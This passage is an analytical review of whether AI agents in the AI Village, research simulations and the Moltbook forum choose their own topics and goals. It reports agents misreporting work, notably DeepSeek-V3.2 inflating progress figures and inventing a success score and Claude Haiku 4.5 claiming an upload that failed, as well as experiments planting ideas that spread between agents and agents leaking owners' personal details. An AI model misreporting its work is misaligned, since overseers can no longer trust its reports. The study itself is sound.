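In February, GPT-5.1 created a set of safety principles for civic projects. About nine agents then all began writing a standard notice based on those principles for the Village's websites at the same time. Although the organiser had invited each agent to choose its own work, a shared source explains this overlap much better than independent choices do. The event log also began with one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, and about a dozen others joined later. They avoided overwriting each other's entries by announcing in the chat which ID numbers they were using.

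Another free round began at the end of March 2026. It ended for some agents on 2 April, with the kickoff message in AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). The others, in a separate chat room called #rest, kept the instruction to pick their own goals until 27 April. Much of the recorded activity in that room was about a single role-playing game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached level 20 as a rogue, and Claude Opus 4.5 counted 6.8 million damage done by its warrior. Organisers had earlier assigned the agents to build and test a role-playing game, so this was probably a continuation of that project. If so, the agents in #rest used their freedom to continue assigned work, and each agent's progress reports kept the game in the others' contexts.

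### Choices that recurred for the same model

Most agents changed subjects over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made art in October, corresponded with people in December, and worked on the Time Capsule in February. GPT-5 moved from research papers to email to calendar files, although all three projects involved organising or checking records.

DeepSeek-V3.2 built dashboards in both December and February. This could reflect a default tendency or the tools it had. The model cannot process images, so the scaffold lets it run commands but not operate a graphical screen. Those tools are better suited to building dashboards from data files than to most projects that require a web browser.

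When an agent returns to a subject, its model and memory are both the same as before, so either could be the cause. Gemini 3 Pro offers a partial comparison because it had been in the Village for less than a month when the December round began. It still joined Gemini 2.5 Pro in cataloguing faults, which suggests a tendency shared by Gemini models, but it could also have picked up the subject from Gemini 2.5 Pro's messages.

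AI Digest added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to the Village to test whether a scaffold based on Claude Code would make it more capable, and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. In February, however, the two copies did different work. The original, which had written to people about philosophy in December, worked with the researcher Mark Carrigan on an invitation to design other agent villages. The second copy wrote more than 20 documents about the Village's history. The same weights can therefore lead to different projects, but one pair of choices is not enough to tell whether the scaffold, the notes or chance explains the difference.

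No agent in these rounds worked alone or with its memory erased to provide a comparison. New arrivals come closest because they have no notes of their own, though they can still read the chat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrived during the February round and wrote 24 essays on its first day, mostly about the problems of groups like the one it had just joined. GLM-5.2, which arrived in the summer, chose a topic with no obvious link to the Village. It built a website matching Chinese proverbs with sayings from other cultures and expanded it from 20 entries to more than 800 in a day, according to AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* (2026). Proverbs are plausibly a default topic for GLM-5.2, but one newcomer's choice is not enough to establish that.

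### Following through

An agent can propose a project and then never work on it. A proposal has guided the agent's actions if the agent works on the project in later turns, especially when the work becomes difficult or something else competes for its time.

By this standard, o3's astronomy bot was a serious choice even though it did not work. The agent spent the October round correcting one formatting error after another. The following week, the organisers told every agent to build a personal website, and o3 kept repairing the bot while it worked on its site. This persistence was not always useful. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that o3 regularly abandoned assigned goals to work on spreadsheets. An agent may also continue a project because its notes contain an unresolved error, whether or not it chose the project itself.

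Claude Opus 4.1 was less consistent and moved between four subjects in the same week. One of its products was a policy framework written as a document, which the organiser had specifically ruled out. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up its news tool after repeatedly failing to get access to the services it needed.

Some of the reported work did not exist. In February, Claude Haiku 4.5 prepared to email 34 volunteers from the park clean-up, then discovered that it had no contact list and that its account could not send messages outside the Village. It later reported adding a section to the handbook, but the upload had failed. Five agents confirmed that the section was missing, and Haiku uploaded it the next morning. Claude Opus 4.5 attributed an invented quotation to a real person but noticed the mistake before publishing the article.

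An agent can report its progress falsely and still do real work on its proposal. During the last week of June 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 ran a campaign to add automated checks to the Village's software projects. Its claims about the share of projects that had them jumped between 8% and 50% within hours. It also used a script that brought the real figure to 50%, though other agents did much of the merging and fixed many of the errors.

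False reports also occur when people choose the goals. From 6 July to 6 November 2026, the organisers put a different personal goal in each agent's system prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed that seven maintainers of outside software projects had received its comments, but another agent found that none had been posted. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for its own success then fell from an invented 98.2 to about 30 (AI Digest, *Each agent*, 2026). False reports are therefore poor evidence that an agent is less committed to a goal it chose itself.

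Some agents worked very persistently on their assigned goals. Claude Opus 5 disproved about 480 mathematical conjectures after a person moved it from word puzzles to mathematics. But these agents worked longer days than those in the three earlier rounds, had their goal repeated in every prompt, and in many cases were newer models. Their persistence therefore does not show that agents stick with assigned goals better than with chosen ones.

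GPT-6.1 Sol joined during this period without a personal goal. It began by reviewing other agents' work and later took on a forecast of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. The reviewing depended on what the group was already doing, but AI Digest's summary does not explain how the agent came to the forecast.

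## Groups of identical agents: whether roles and shared ideas form

The AI Village's agents run on different models, so when two of them choose different projects, an observer cannot tell whether the difference comes from their models or their histories. If all the agents are copies of one model, the only possible causes are their contexts and chance.

### Ten copies in an empty field

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They scattered ten agents over a 50-by-50 grid with wraparound edges. All ten ran at a temperature of 0.7 on Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from 2023 that is far weaker than current ones. The agents started with no personality, memory or task, and their contexts differed only in the agent's name, such as "Agent0", and its coordinates.

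Each of the 100 steps went as follows:

1. Every agent wrote a message, based on its memory and the messages it had last received.
2. The program delivered each message to all agents within five squares, counting diagonals. An agent with no neighbours received the text "No Messages".
3. Every agent wrote a new summary of its situation, which replaced its old memory.
4. Every agent moved one square or stayed where it was.

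An agent's whole past therefore had to fit into a summary of at most 256 tokens (roughly 200 words). Agents could stand still, but they had to write a message at every step, so the experiment concerns selection, not initiation.

After the first step, Agent0's memory recorded that it had no specific goal. By step 100, its memory described an alliance of ten agents searching for hidden treasure, with votes, rotating leadership and regular check-ins. The grid contained no treasure or any other object. The preprint by Takata and colleagues includes the messages in which parts of such stories first appeared. One agent mentioned a nearby cave system at step 4. Agent0 mentioned a hidden treasure at step 10 and, six steps later, trees that formed a pattern "almost like a map". Agents in one neighbouring cluster shared the ideas of the cave and a hill, while those in another shared the treasure and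 the trees.

This is a small-scale case of a group pursuing a project that nobody assigned. The subject probably came from the model's defaults, since caves and treasure are common in adventure games and the prompt described a field with coordinates. Neighbours shared a story because they exchanged messages. Hashtags also spread through messages. Agent0 used three in its first message, Agent1 copied them, and Agent8 adopted them after joining the pair.

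Takata and colleagues also plotted the agents' texts so that similar ones lay close together. Messages clustered around a few topics, while memories stayed spread out. Takata and colleagues suggest that messages converge because they pass between agents, whereas memories remain private. Part of the spread may also come from details such as the agent's own name and position, which open the printed memory from step 1. Such details would separate the agents' memories even if the rest were identical.

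### Whether the agents differed by more than chance

Takata and colleagues also gave each agent the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a personality test, before the first step and after the last. The test has 93 two-choice questions and assigns one letter on each of four scales, such as E for extraversion or I for introversion.

| Type | Agents at the start | Agents after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| INFJ | 9 | 0 |
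| INTJ | 1 | 0 |
| ISTJ | 0 | 4 |
| ENTJ | 0 | 3 |
| ESFJ, ESTJ, ISFJ | 0 | 1 each |

Five types from near-identical beginnings looks like a lot, but chance could produce as many. Every agent scored J both times, so only three letters varied. At the start, scores on those three scales were close to 50%, where a few changed answers can flip a letter. If a coin toss had decided each of the three letters, the expected number of different types among ten agents would be:

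8 × (1 − (7/8)¹⁰) ≈ 5.9

The number of types is therefore not evidence that the agents differed by more than chance. The individual answers are more informative, because eight of the ten agents gave the same answers to all 93 questions at the start. The test therefore added little noise, so the later differences probably came from the agents' memories.

But ten isolated copies would also write different memory summaries, because sampling involves chance and each copy is in a different place. Takata and colleagues controlled for this with ten runs in which no messages could reach another agent. More personality types appeared when agents could communicate than when they could not. The researchers report no significance test for this comparison and didn't estimate how much the types would vary between repeated runs of one agent. Over these runs, ENTJ was the most common type whether or not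 the agents could communicate, which suggests that the model tends toward it.

Movement provides better evidence that the agents affected one another. Agents often stayed in place when messages could reach them, but rarely otherwise. However, some began to stay only after meeting others, so this looks more like a response to company than a lasting role. Takata and colleagues suggest that the ENTJ and ISTJ types may correspond to leaders and followers, but they do not report checking whether the ENTJ agents led. A follow-up, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), again found that messages converged while memories stayed individual. It describes an altruistic role that nobody had programmed. However, it also describes a single agent that produced three types of message at different steps, and it attributes this variation to the situation rather than to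 fixed roles.

Chance can also create lasting differences between identical agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in a much simpler setting. An agent had to pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers, and could see each peer's record so far. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The researchers ran this 30 times with each of three models, including GPT-5. The runs clustered at two extremes, where the agent chose the same peer nearly every time, and in many runs that was the worse peer. A few early results had given copies with the same weights and instructions opposite habits, which someone comparing two of them might well describe as a difference in character.

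### Roles that develop without assignment

If copies of a model readily took on different roles in conversation, their behavior should vary about as much as that of different models. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, tested this by comparing eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B with mixed groups of seven different models plus an eighth member that returned only error messages. The groups discussed a brief for a food delivery app, and each agent's instructions gave its nickname and the names of the others.

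Two language models labelled every message for five kinds of behaviour, such as leading and agreeing. El Kandoussi then compared how often agents in the same group showed each kind. Average cosine similarity was 0.85 among the copies and 0.56 in the mixed groups. An agent wrote only about 11 messages per run, so even agents with identical tendencies would score below 1, and the copies may have differed very little. Similarity in the mixed groups rose to 0.89 when the system prompt was empty, so different weights alone were not enough to produce variety.

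El Kandoussi argues that interaction creates the differences, because agents working alone showed any of the five behaviours in only 4.2% of messages, compared with 64.3% in mixed groups. This comparison is weak, since an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with. The agents also worked from an assigned brief, so the experiment measured how they took part in a discussion, not which topics they would have raised.

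In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents named their own roles for each task, and none settled into a fixed position. Groups of eight used 5,006 different role names in total, and groups of 64 used 5,010. A developed role should persist when the subject changes, so these names are closer to descriptions of the current job than to roles. The agents could also decline to take part, and in one experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing had chosen to withdraw.

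*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that memory can make agents with the same weights behave differently. The study ran a social world of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point. All the agents used one Qwen model and wrote their own memories, but each had a different written persona, so they were not identical. The agents had no task, and at each turn they could post, reply, write to memory or stop.

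The researchers then swapped personas or memories between an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and 20 ordinary agents. Across 105 personality measures, either swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor, with memory having a slightly larger effect than persona. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the two effects must overlap, as expected given that the authoritarian agent had written its memories in character. All 20 pairs involved that one agent, and the relative effects of memory and persona might differ with another donor. In a separate test, agents that swapped both memories and conversation records behaved like their donors from the next turn on.

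Running the same world ten times also let Alisch and colleagues check whether patterns were due to chance. In every run, agents first contacted many others and later talked mostly with a few partners. Pairs that formed in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as expected by chance, even after accounting for some agents being more sociable than others. This result held only for the main combination of model and personas. The personas were the same in every run, which may partly explain why certain pairs kept forming.

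None of these experiments measured whether a difference between agents changed the projects they proposed. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, but it had no controlled comparison. The team, which includes all three researchers from the ten-agent experiment, gave six agents computers, online accounts and a budget, and let them run for about 12 weeks without an assigned task. Two agents, sami and uro, used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but sami mainly wrote essays and uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Each agent had its own memory and a self-description it could rewrite, so an early choice could easily have become a speciality.

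To track how distinct the agents became, Masumori and colleagues computed a silhouette score for their texts:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is a text's average distance from the same agent's other texts, and *b* is its average distance from the texts of the most similar other agent. A score near 0 means the agents' texts overlap, and a score near 1 means each agent's texts form a separate group. For work the agents did on their own, the score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. In the group chat it remained near zero, so most of the differences did not show up there. The six agents used four different models, so their histories may not explain the whole rise.

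The same project contains one of the few direct observations of initiation. Masumori and colleagues counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had posted in the previous 15 minutes. Such messages stayed rare for the first weeks, even as more agents joined. The researchers had built the system on OpenClaw, whose default instructions described the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and encouraged it to stay silent when idle. In late April, they replaced these instructions with text describing the agent as artificial life, and spontaneous messages then increased steeply. They made other changes around the same time and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects. Still, the timing suggests that the instructions had more to do with the agents' initiative than the number of agents did.

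### Groups that settle on one answer

Copies of a model can also become more alike through interaction. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied this with groups of 24 to 200 copies. In each round, the program paired two agents at random and asked each to pick a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents saw a record of their last five rounds, and their instructions did not mention a wider group. The groups still settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds per agent.

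Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference between them. With only Q and M on the list, agents with an empty memory chose the two about equally often in all four models tested. In groups, one letter usually won. The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 70B through an agent's first three rounds:

| Round | Share choosing M |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8% |
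| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

The preference for M comes from how the model responds to a mixed record. Suppose an agent plays Q against M and then M against Q, failing to match both times. It next chooses M 54.9% of the time. An agent with the same record but the letters swapped chooses Q only 15.2% of the time, whereas the two rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. M therefore gains a small lead and appears in more matches, and the agents that choose it earn more points.

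The bias is a group effect in that asking a fresh agent to pick a letter would not reveal it. But each percentage describes one agent's response to one record, so giving a lone agent such records could reveal the bias.

Agents also tend to agree when they gain nothing by it. ScienceAlert describes a 2026 study in *Science Advances* by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, who tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. The program then showed one agent at a time all the others' choices and had it choose again. The agents had no memory and received no reward, yet most models tended to follow the majority.

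The researchers found that the models all obeyed the same law as a standard physical model of a magnet, and differed only in the strength of the pull towards the majority. In the textbook form of that model, the probability of choosing option A is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βm))

Here *m* is the share of agents on A minus the share on B, and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. Suppose 60% of a group has chosen A, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent chooses A with a probability of 69%, which is above 60%, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, and the group drifts back towards an even split. Groups could be expected to agree up to a size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested.

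These experiments provide much less evidence about how a group arrives at a topic, because the researchers supplied the options and no agent had to come up with one. Ashery and colleagues also rewarded agents for matching each other's choices, and De Marzo and colleagues gave the agents little to go on except other agents' choices. With an open question, agents can give different answers without conflict, as when one Village agent wrote essays while another built a calendar tool. The results are more relevant once several proposals are in the chat. The agents then have something like a list to choose from, and a proposal could win mainly because it attracted support early.

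### Planted ideas that look like the group's own

A group can appear to have invented a project that somebody gave to one of its members. The best-known example is the Valentine's Day party in *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a town of 25 agents. The researchers wrote the intention to hold a party into one agent's starting description, so the group did not come up with the idea. Without any scripting, the agents then passed on invitations and some turned up at the right time.

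The source of an idea can be hard to recognise after a few exchanges, because agents restate the idea in terms of their own work. In the whale experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the planted agent opened by asking the others about their last "breach", meaning a moment of insight. One coding agent answered by reflecting on the text-encoding functions it had been writing and concluded that "preservation matters". The planted agent later proposed a map of underwater listening sites, and an agent that had started with no interest in whales recruited others to the project. Someone who read only the later messages could easily have taken the project for the group's own idea.

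A single persistent agent can sometimes change what a group does. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had settled on one letter and added agents that always chose a different one. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure came from groups of 48, where 2% is one agent.

To get their ideas to spread, Papadopoulos and colleagues had to use a language model to rewrite the planted instructions over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. Their results therefore do not show how quickly an ordinary suggestion would spread. They counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. Harmless ideas generally spread further than harmful ones. Both kinds spread poorly when the planted agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to persuade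 the rest.

Many of the evolved instructions shared a vocabulary of consciousness, echoes and resonance, largely regardless of the idea they promoted. Papadopoulos and colleagues think this may be because models already associate such language with the spread of ideas. If so, some of the language around the planted agent's idea came from the models' defaults.

Joint projects can also grow out of assigned tasks rather than open questions. In July 2026, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a large group of OpenAI agents under test started from an assigned task and organised a joint effort that nobody had requested.

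Papadopoulos and colleagues found that idle agents with no existing task or identity were more susceptible to other agents' ideas than agents that had one. Agents that have just received an open question are in a similar position, so the first specific suggestion in the chat may have an unusually strong influence on what the group does next.

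## Moltbook: which topics the agents chose themselves

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. Within days of its opening in late January 2026, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity. News coverage often presented these posts as the agents' own ideas. Every agent has an owner who can change the text it receives at any time, and outsiders see only the posts. In the experiments with copies of one model, researchers knew what text each agent had received.

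### How an agent comes to post

Moltbook's agents mostly run on OpenClaw. To join, an owner sends the agent a link to a set of instructions, as Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes. The agent installs the files and registers an account, and the owner claims it with a post on X. After that, a typical post comes about as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the agent its scheduled wake-up message.
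2. The agent reads its checklist. Moltbook's instructions add an entry to it: if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, fetch a file from Moltbook's website and follow it.
3. The context now holds the agent's personality file (SOUL.md), its operating rules (AGENTS.md), any notes it has loaded, and Moltbook's instructions. The agent then fetches the feed, which adds other agents' topics.
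4. The model outputs a post, a comment, a vote or nothing, and the agent records the time of its visit.

The agent can decline to post, although some of its instructions discourage silence. ClawHub's *AyliFox Agent*, an unofficial copy of Moltbook's instructions, suggests posting "when you have something to share" but adds that communities need participation. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces OpenClaw's default operating rules. Under these rules, the agent should not simply reply HEARTBEAT_OK every time, but it should stay quiet if nothing is new. It should also ask its owner before posting anything in public, which conflicts with posting regularly on a forum.

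Several of these texts suggest topics. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) lists three suggestions from Moltbook's instructions: something the agent helped its human with that day, a request for advice on a tricky problem, and a discussion about the life of an AI agent. OpenClaw's default personality file describes the agent as "becoming someone" and as waking up fresh each session, with only its files as memory. An agent with that file in its context can bring up identity or memory without prompting from its owner or another agent. Wilson and colleagues print an exchange in which two of their agents, both with the default file, discuss what remains of a memory if every use alters it.

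A post's topic can also come from more than one source. Willison quotes a post in which an agent described gaining remote control of its owner's Android phone and linked to a guide. The topic probably came from work the agent had done for its owner, but it also fits the platform's suggestion to share such work. The agent may have chosen only which job to write about and how to word the post.

The owner can rewrite any of the files or, according to OpenClaw's documentation, wake the agent immediately with a message of their own. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that owners can also ask for a post, on anything or on a set topic. In the first days, people may not have needed an agent to post. Li cites a 404 Media investigation that found an exposed database let anyone post under any agent's name.

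The number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many were choosing topics. Fortune (2026) reports more than 1.6 million registrations but only about 17,000 human owners, and one security researcher said he had told his agent to register a million accounts. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 20,894 agents had posted anything by 2 February.

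### Posting times as evidence of human involvement

Li tried to separate agents that acted on their own from agents that acted on a person's request by looking at when they posted. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, Li argues, whereas a person prompts an agent at any time. Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks and calculated a coefficient of variation for each account:

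CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 3, 5, 3 and 5 hours average 4 hours with a standard deviation of 1 hour, so the coefficient is 0.25. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average 4 hours, but their coefficient is 1.3.

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had the five posts Li required. Of these, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 29.9% ambiguous and 54.8% human-influenced.

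This method works only if an agent posts nearly every time it visits. Suppose an agent visits at fixed intervals and posts on each visit with probability *p*, independently of earlier visits. The number of visits from one post to the next then has an average of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first gives:

CoV = √(1 − *p*)

The length of the interval cancels out, so only the probability of posting matters.

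| Chance of posting on each visit | Average gap with four-hour visits | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| 90% | 4.4 hours | 0.32 | Autonomous |
| 75% | 5.3 hours | 0.50 | On the boundary |
| 50% | 8 hours | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| 10% | 40 hours | 0.95 | Ambiguous |

An agent therefore has to post on more than three in four visits to count as autonomous, even if no person ever intervenes. These are long-run values, so an account with only five posts could land in a different category by chance. But the method tends to leave out agents that often choose silence. Their posts would be the best evidence of initiation, because these agents have shown that they can visit without posting.

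Random silence cannot push the long-run coefficient above 1, so it does not explain why more than half the accounts were irregular. Other features of the scaffold also make posting less regular. OpenClaw lets an owner restrict wake-ups to certain hours. An agent that posts every four hours only from 08:00 to midnight has three gaps of 4 hours and one of 12 hours each day. Its coefficient is about 0.58, which is already outside the autonomous category. OpenClaw also skips a scheduled wake-up when the agent is busy.

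The accounts that looked regular may not have been typical agents either. Li reports that they posted a median of 11.3 times a day, compared with 5.0 for irregular accounts. An agent that visits every four hours and posts once per visit can post at most six times a day, so the typical regular account was not following Moltbook's standard schedule. Some owners may have set a shorter interval, such as the 30 minutes in the copy on ClawHub, and others may have run a simple script.

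More importantly, the timing of a post does not show who chose its topic:

| | Owner set the topic | Agent chose the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Regular posting | The personality file tells the agent to promote a product on every visit | The agent writes about something from its notes on every visit |
| Irregular posting | The owner asks for a post about a particular subject | The owner asks for a post about anything, or the agent often stays silent |

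Li found that 64% of a group of 156 similar posts about "CLAW Mint" had the regular timing that Li associates with autonomy. But $CLAW is one of the terms Li used to identify cryptocurrency promotion, and an owner who wants to mint or promote a token has an obvious reason to schedule the job. The regular timing of these posts may therefore not indicate autonomy.

Li checked the timing method against two other signs of human involvement: promotional or task-like wording, and features of the owner's X account, such as having no followers. Neither was associated with posting times. Li concludes that the three signs measure different things, which may be right, but the result also means that neither sign confirms the timing method. Li accepts that confirmation has to come from elsewhere.

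### What the shutdown can prove

Li tried to get that confirmation from an outage. Moltbook went offline on 31 January, after researchers at the security company Wiz discovered the open database. When the site returned on 3 February, every agent's login token had been reset, so a person had to reconnect each agent. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this as evidence that people were directly operating the irregular accounts.

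The comparison is partly circular. The shutdown left a very long gap in the record of any account that posted before it and soon after it, and that gap raises the account's coefficient. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing this one. Suppose an agent has 60 gaps between posts, of which 59 last exactly four hours and one spans the shutdown. Its coefficient would be 1.1 if the shutdown lasted about 44 hours, as Li says, or 1.6 if it lasted almost 68 hours, as the start and end times in the paper imply. In both cases, Li's method would class this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced.

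Li's figures for shorter periods suggest that the long gap caused by the shutdown lowered the share of autonomous accounts. The share was 47.9% for 3–6 February and 39.3% for 7–10 February, neither of which includes the shutdown, compared with 15.3% for the whole two weeks. Short periods may also favour accounts that post often and rarely skip a visit, so the gap might not explain the whole difference.

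Li also gives two incompatible accounts of the restart. In one, human-operated agents came back first. In the other, scheduled agents resumed before their owners re-engaged because they needed no reconfiguration, which contradicts the statement that every token had been reset.

A better test would classify each account using only its posts from before the shutdown, then compare how quickly the accounts returned. But even a clear result would mainly show which owners were attentive. An owner who reconnects an agent within an hour may still let it choose its own topics, and one who takes a week may have written a personality file that determines every post.

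### Six viral themes

Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention outside Moltbook, including Crustafarianism, a mock religion based on crustaceans and moulting. For each theme, Li used keywords to find the earliest post, checked the timing of the account that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share after the restart | Li's conclusion |
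|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold (10.2% to 4.0%) | Probably started by a human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold (0.51% to 0.18%) | Probably started by a human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold (0.43% to 0.06%) | Probably started by a human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold (17.2% to 4.4%) | Suggested by the platform |
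| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold (0.75% to 0.48%) | Unclear |

Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the first accounts had a timing classification. Of all the classified accounts, 15.3% were autonomous. If timing had nothing to do with who started a theme, those four would be like a random sample of the classified accounts, and the chance that none of them was autonomous would be 0.847⁴, or 51%.

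The falls in popularity are not much stronger evidence. Li classed a theme as probably human if either its first account was irregular or its share had more than halved. But "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions, fell further than consciousness. The mix of accounts also changed across the shutdown, and promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0%. Other themes could therefore lose share even if nobody had stopped prompting them.

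Consciousness is the theme that is easiest to explain without human involvement. Copies of Claude bring it up in free conversation, Moltbook suggests discussing agent life, and OpenClaw's default personality file invites reflection on identity. Willison, who browsed the site in its first days, described such posts as expected science fiction. Li considers the earliest one, which connected error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, too sophisticated for "an untrained system" and more like careful human writing, but current models can easily write such text. The first account to use a keyword also need not be the source of later posts. Li found that 88.3% of the consciousness content was new posts rather than replies and interprets this as a sign that people injected content, but many agents independently defaulting to the same topic would produce the same pattern.

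The evidence of human involvement is better in particular cases. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. Four accounts also wrote 32.4% of the comments Li first collected, almost all of them on 5 February, and often commented on the same post within seconds of each other. These findings are good reasons to distrust viral screenshots and raw comment counts, but they do not show what share of ordinary posts had topics chosen by a person.

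### Owners' interests without a direct request

An owner can influence an agent's topics without asking it to post. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents with their owners' accounts on X and compared their writing on 43 features. Six of these were topics, such as cryptocurrency, software development and philosophy, and the rest covered values, emotion and style. Owners who used more words associated with a feature tended to have agents that did the same, and agents resembled their own owners more than randomly chosen users.

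Luo and colleagues think that much of this resemblance builds up during everyday use, as owners give their agents tasks, feedback and access to documents. They point out that agents with no public description also resembled their owners, and that agent-owner pairs that were alike in one respect tended to be alike in others. But the personality file, which outsiders cannot see, could also explain both findings. An owner could leave the public description blank and still write a long personality file, and that file could produce a resemblance in topics, values and style at once.

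The study provides clearer evidence that owners' information enters the agents' contexts. In their public posts, 34.6% of the agents revealed personal details about their owners, including jobs, health problems and finances, that were missing from the agents' public descriptions. Agents that resembled their owners more closely overall were more likely to do this.

The data from Luo and colleagues cannot confirm their description of the posts as self-initiated, with the agent choosing each topic independently. An owner interested in trading might ask for a post about trading, might write the subject into a file, or might simply have discussed it with the agent the day before. All three would produce the same match between the owner's interest and the post's topic, but only in the third case would the agent have selected the topic from its history.

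### Changing the personality file, the model and the memory

Wilson and colleagues avoided part of this uncertainty by running their own agents on Moltbook, so they knew what their files contained. They ran thirteen agents for a week in 2026, with about 400 sessions each. A control agent used OpenClaw's default files and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had a different personality file, four ran on a different model, and four had different operating rules, which for two of them included an instruction to keep no memory.

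| Agent | Difference from the control | Average words per post or comment | Communities used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 92 | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality: speaks rarely and briefly | 9 | 5 |
| Mirror | Personality: adapts to others' tone | 84 | 4 |
| Contrarian | Personality: challenges consensus | 122 | 7 |
| Explainer | Personality: explains everything fully | 261 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 5 |
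| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 6 |
| Maverick | Free rules, with memory | 89 | 8 |
| Drifter | Free rules, no memory | 66 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Cautious rules, with memory | 85 | 4 |
| Ghost | Cautious rules, no memory | 93 | 11 |

The personality files strongly affected style. Oracle's file describes an agent that prefers one precise sentence to a paragraph, and Oracle averaged nine words. Contrarian used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the control. An owner writes these roles, so the differences between the agents did not develop through contact with other agents.

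It is less clear whether the files changed the agents' topics. Contrarian often took part in communities about philosophy and AI, which fits its file's instructions to seek out threads with strong consensus or hype. But Wilson and colleagues measured topics only by counting the communities, or subforums, in which an agent wrote. This count would be higher for an agent that repeated itself in eight communities than for one that discussed ten subjects in the General community alone. The full results also omit the number of posts and comments per agent, which matters because an agent that writes more has more chances to enter a new community.

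Ghost used the most communities, 11, although its rules told it to be wary of joining new ones. Wilson and colleagues call this the most counterintuitive result in the study. They suggest that without a memory, Ghost did not develop habits that tied it to particular communities. This explanation fits the cautious agents, since the one with memory used only 4 communities, but not the agents with free rules, where the one with memory used 8 and the one without used 5.

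With one agent per condition, either difference could be due to chance. Two agents with identical files might differ just as much, because an early reply in a new community brings notifications that draw the agent back there. Drifter and Ghost may also have retained some memory. The researchers wiped the memory files and told both agents not to consult earlier sessions, but OpenClaw kept one continuous session per agent, so earlier messages could have remained in the context.

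The comparison between models has a different weakness, because the wording of the scheduled message changed along with the model. The message told the control to "engage per your SOUL.md personality" and told the other four simply to engage with the platform. Those four had the same default files as the control and all used fewer communities, so the results do not support Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that the control's wide range came from the files and not from its model. The control's model, Gemini, or its different message is a more likely explanation.

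The experiment is also a limited test of initiation. In every session, the checklist required each agent to read the 25 newest posts, pick three that interested it and comment on them. The agent could then write a new post "if inspired". The agents therefore selected mostly from topics that others had already raised. Wilson and colleagues merged posts and comments in their measures, so the results do not show how often each agent wrote a new post.

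The thirteen agents could still help check Li's method. They posted publicly, their schedule is known, and no person chose their individual posts, although the researchers sometimes had to restart sessions by hand. If many of them posted at irregular intervals, that would show directly that irregular timing does not require an owner's request. Li names the lack of such known cases as a limitation.

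### Output that narrows over the weeks

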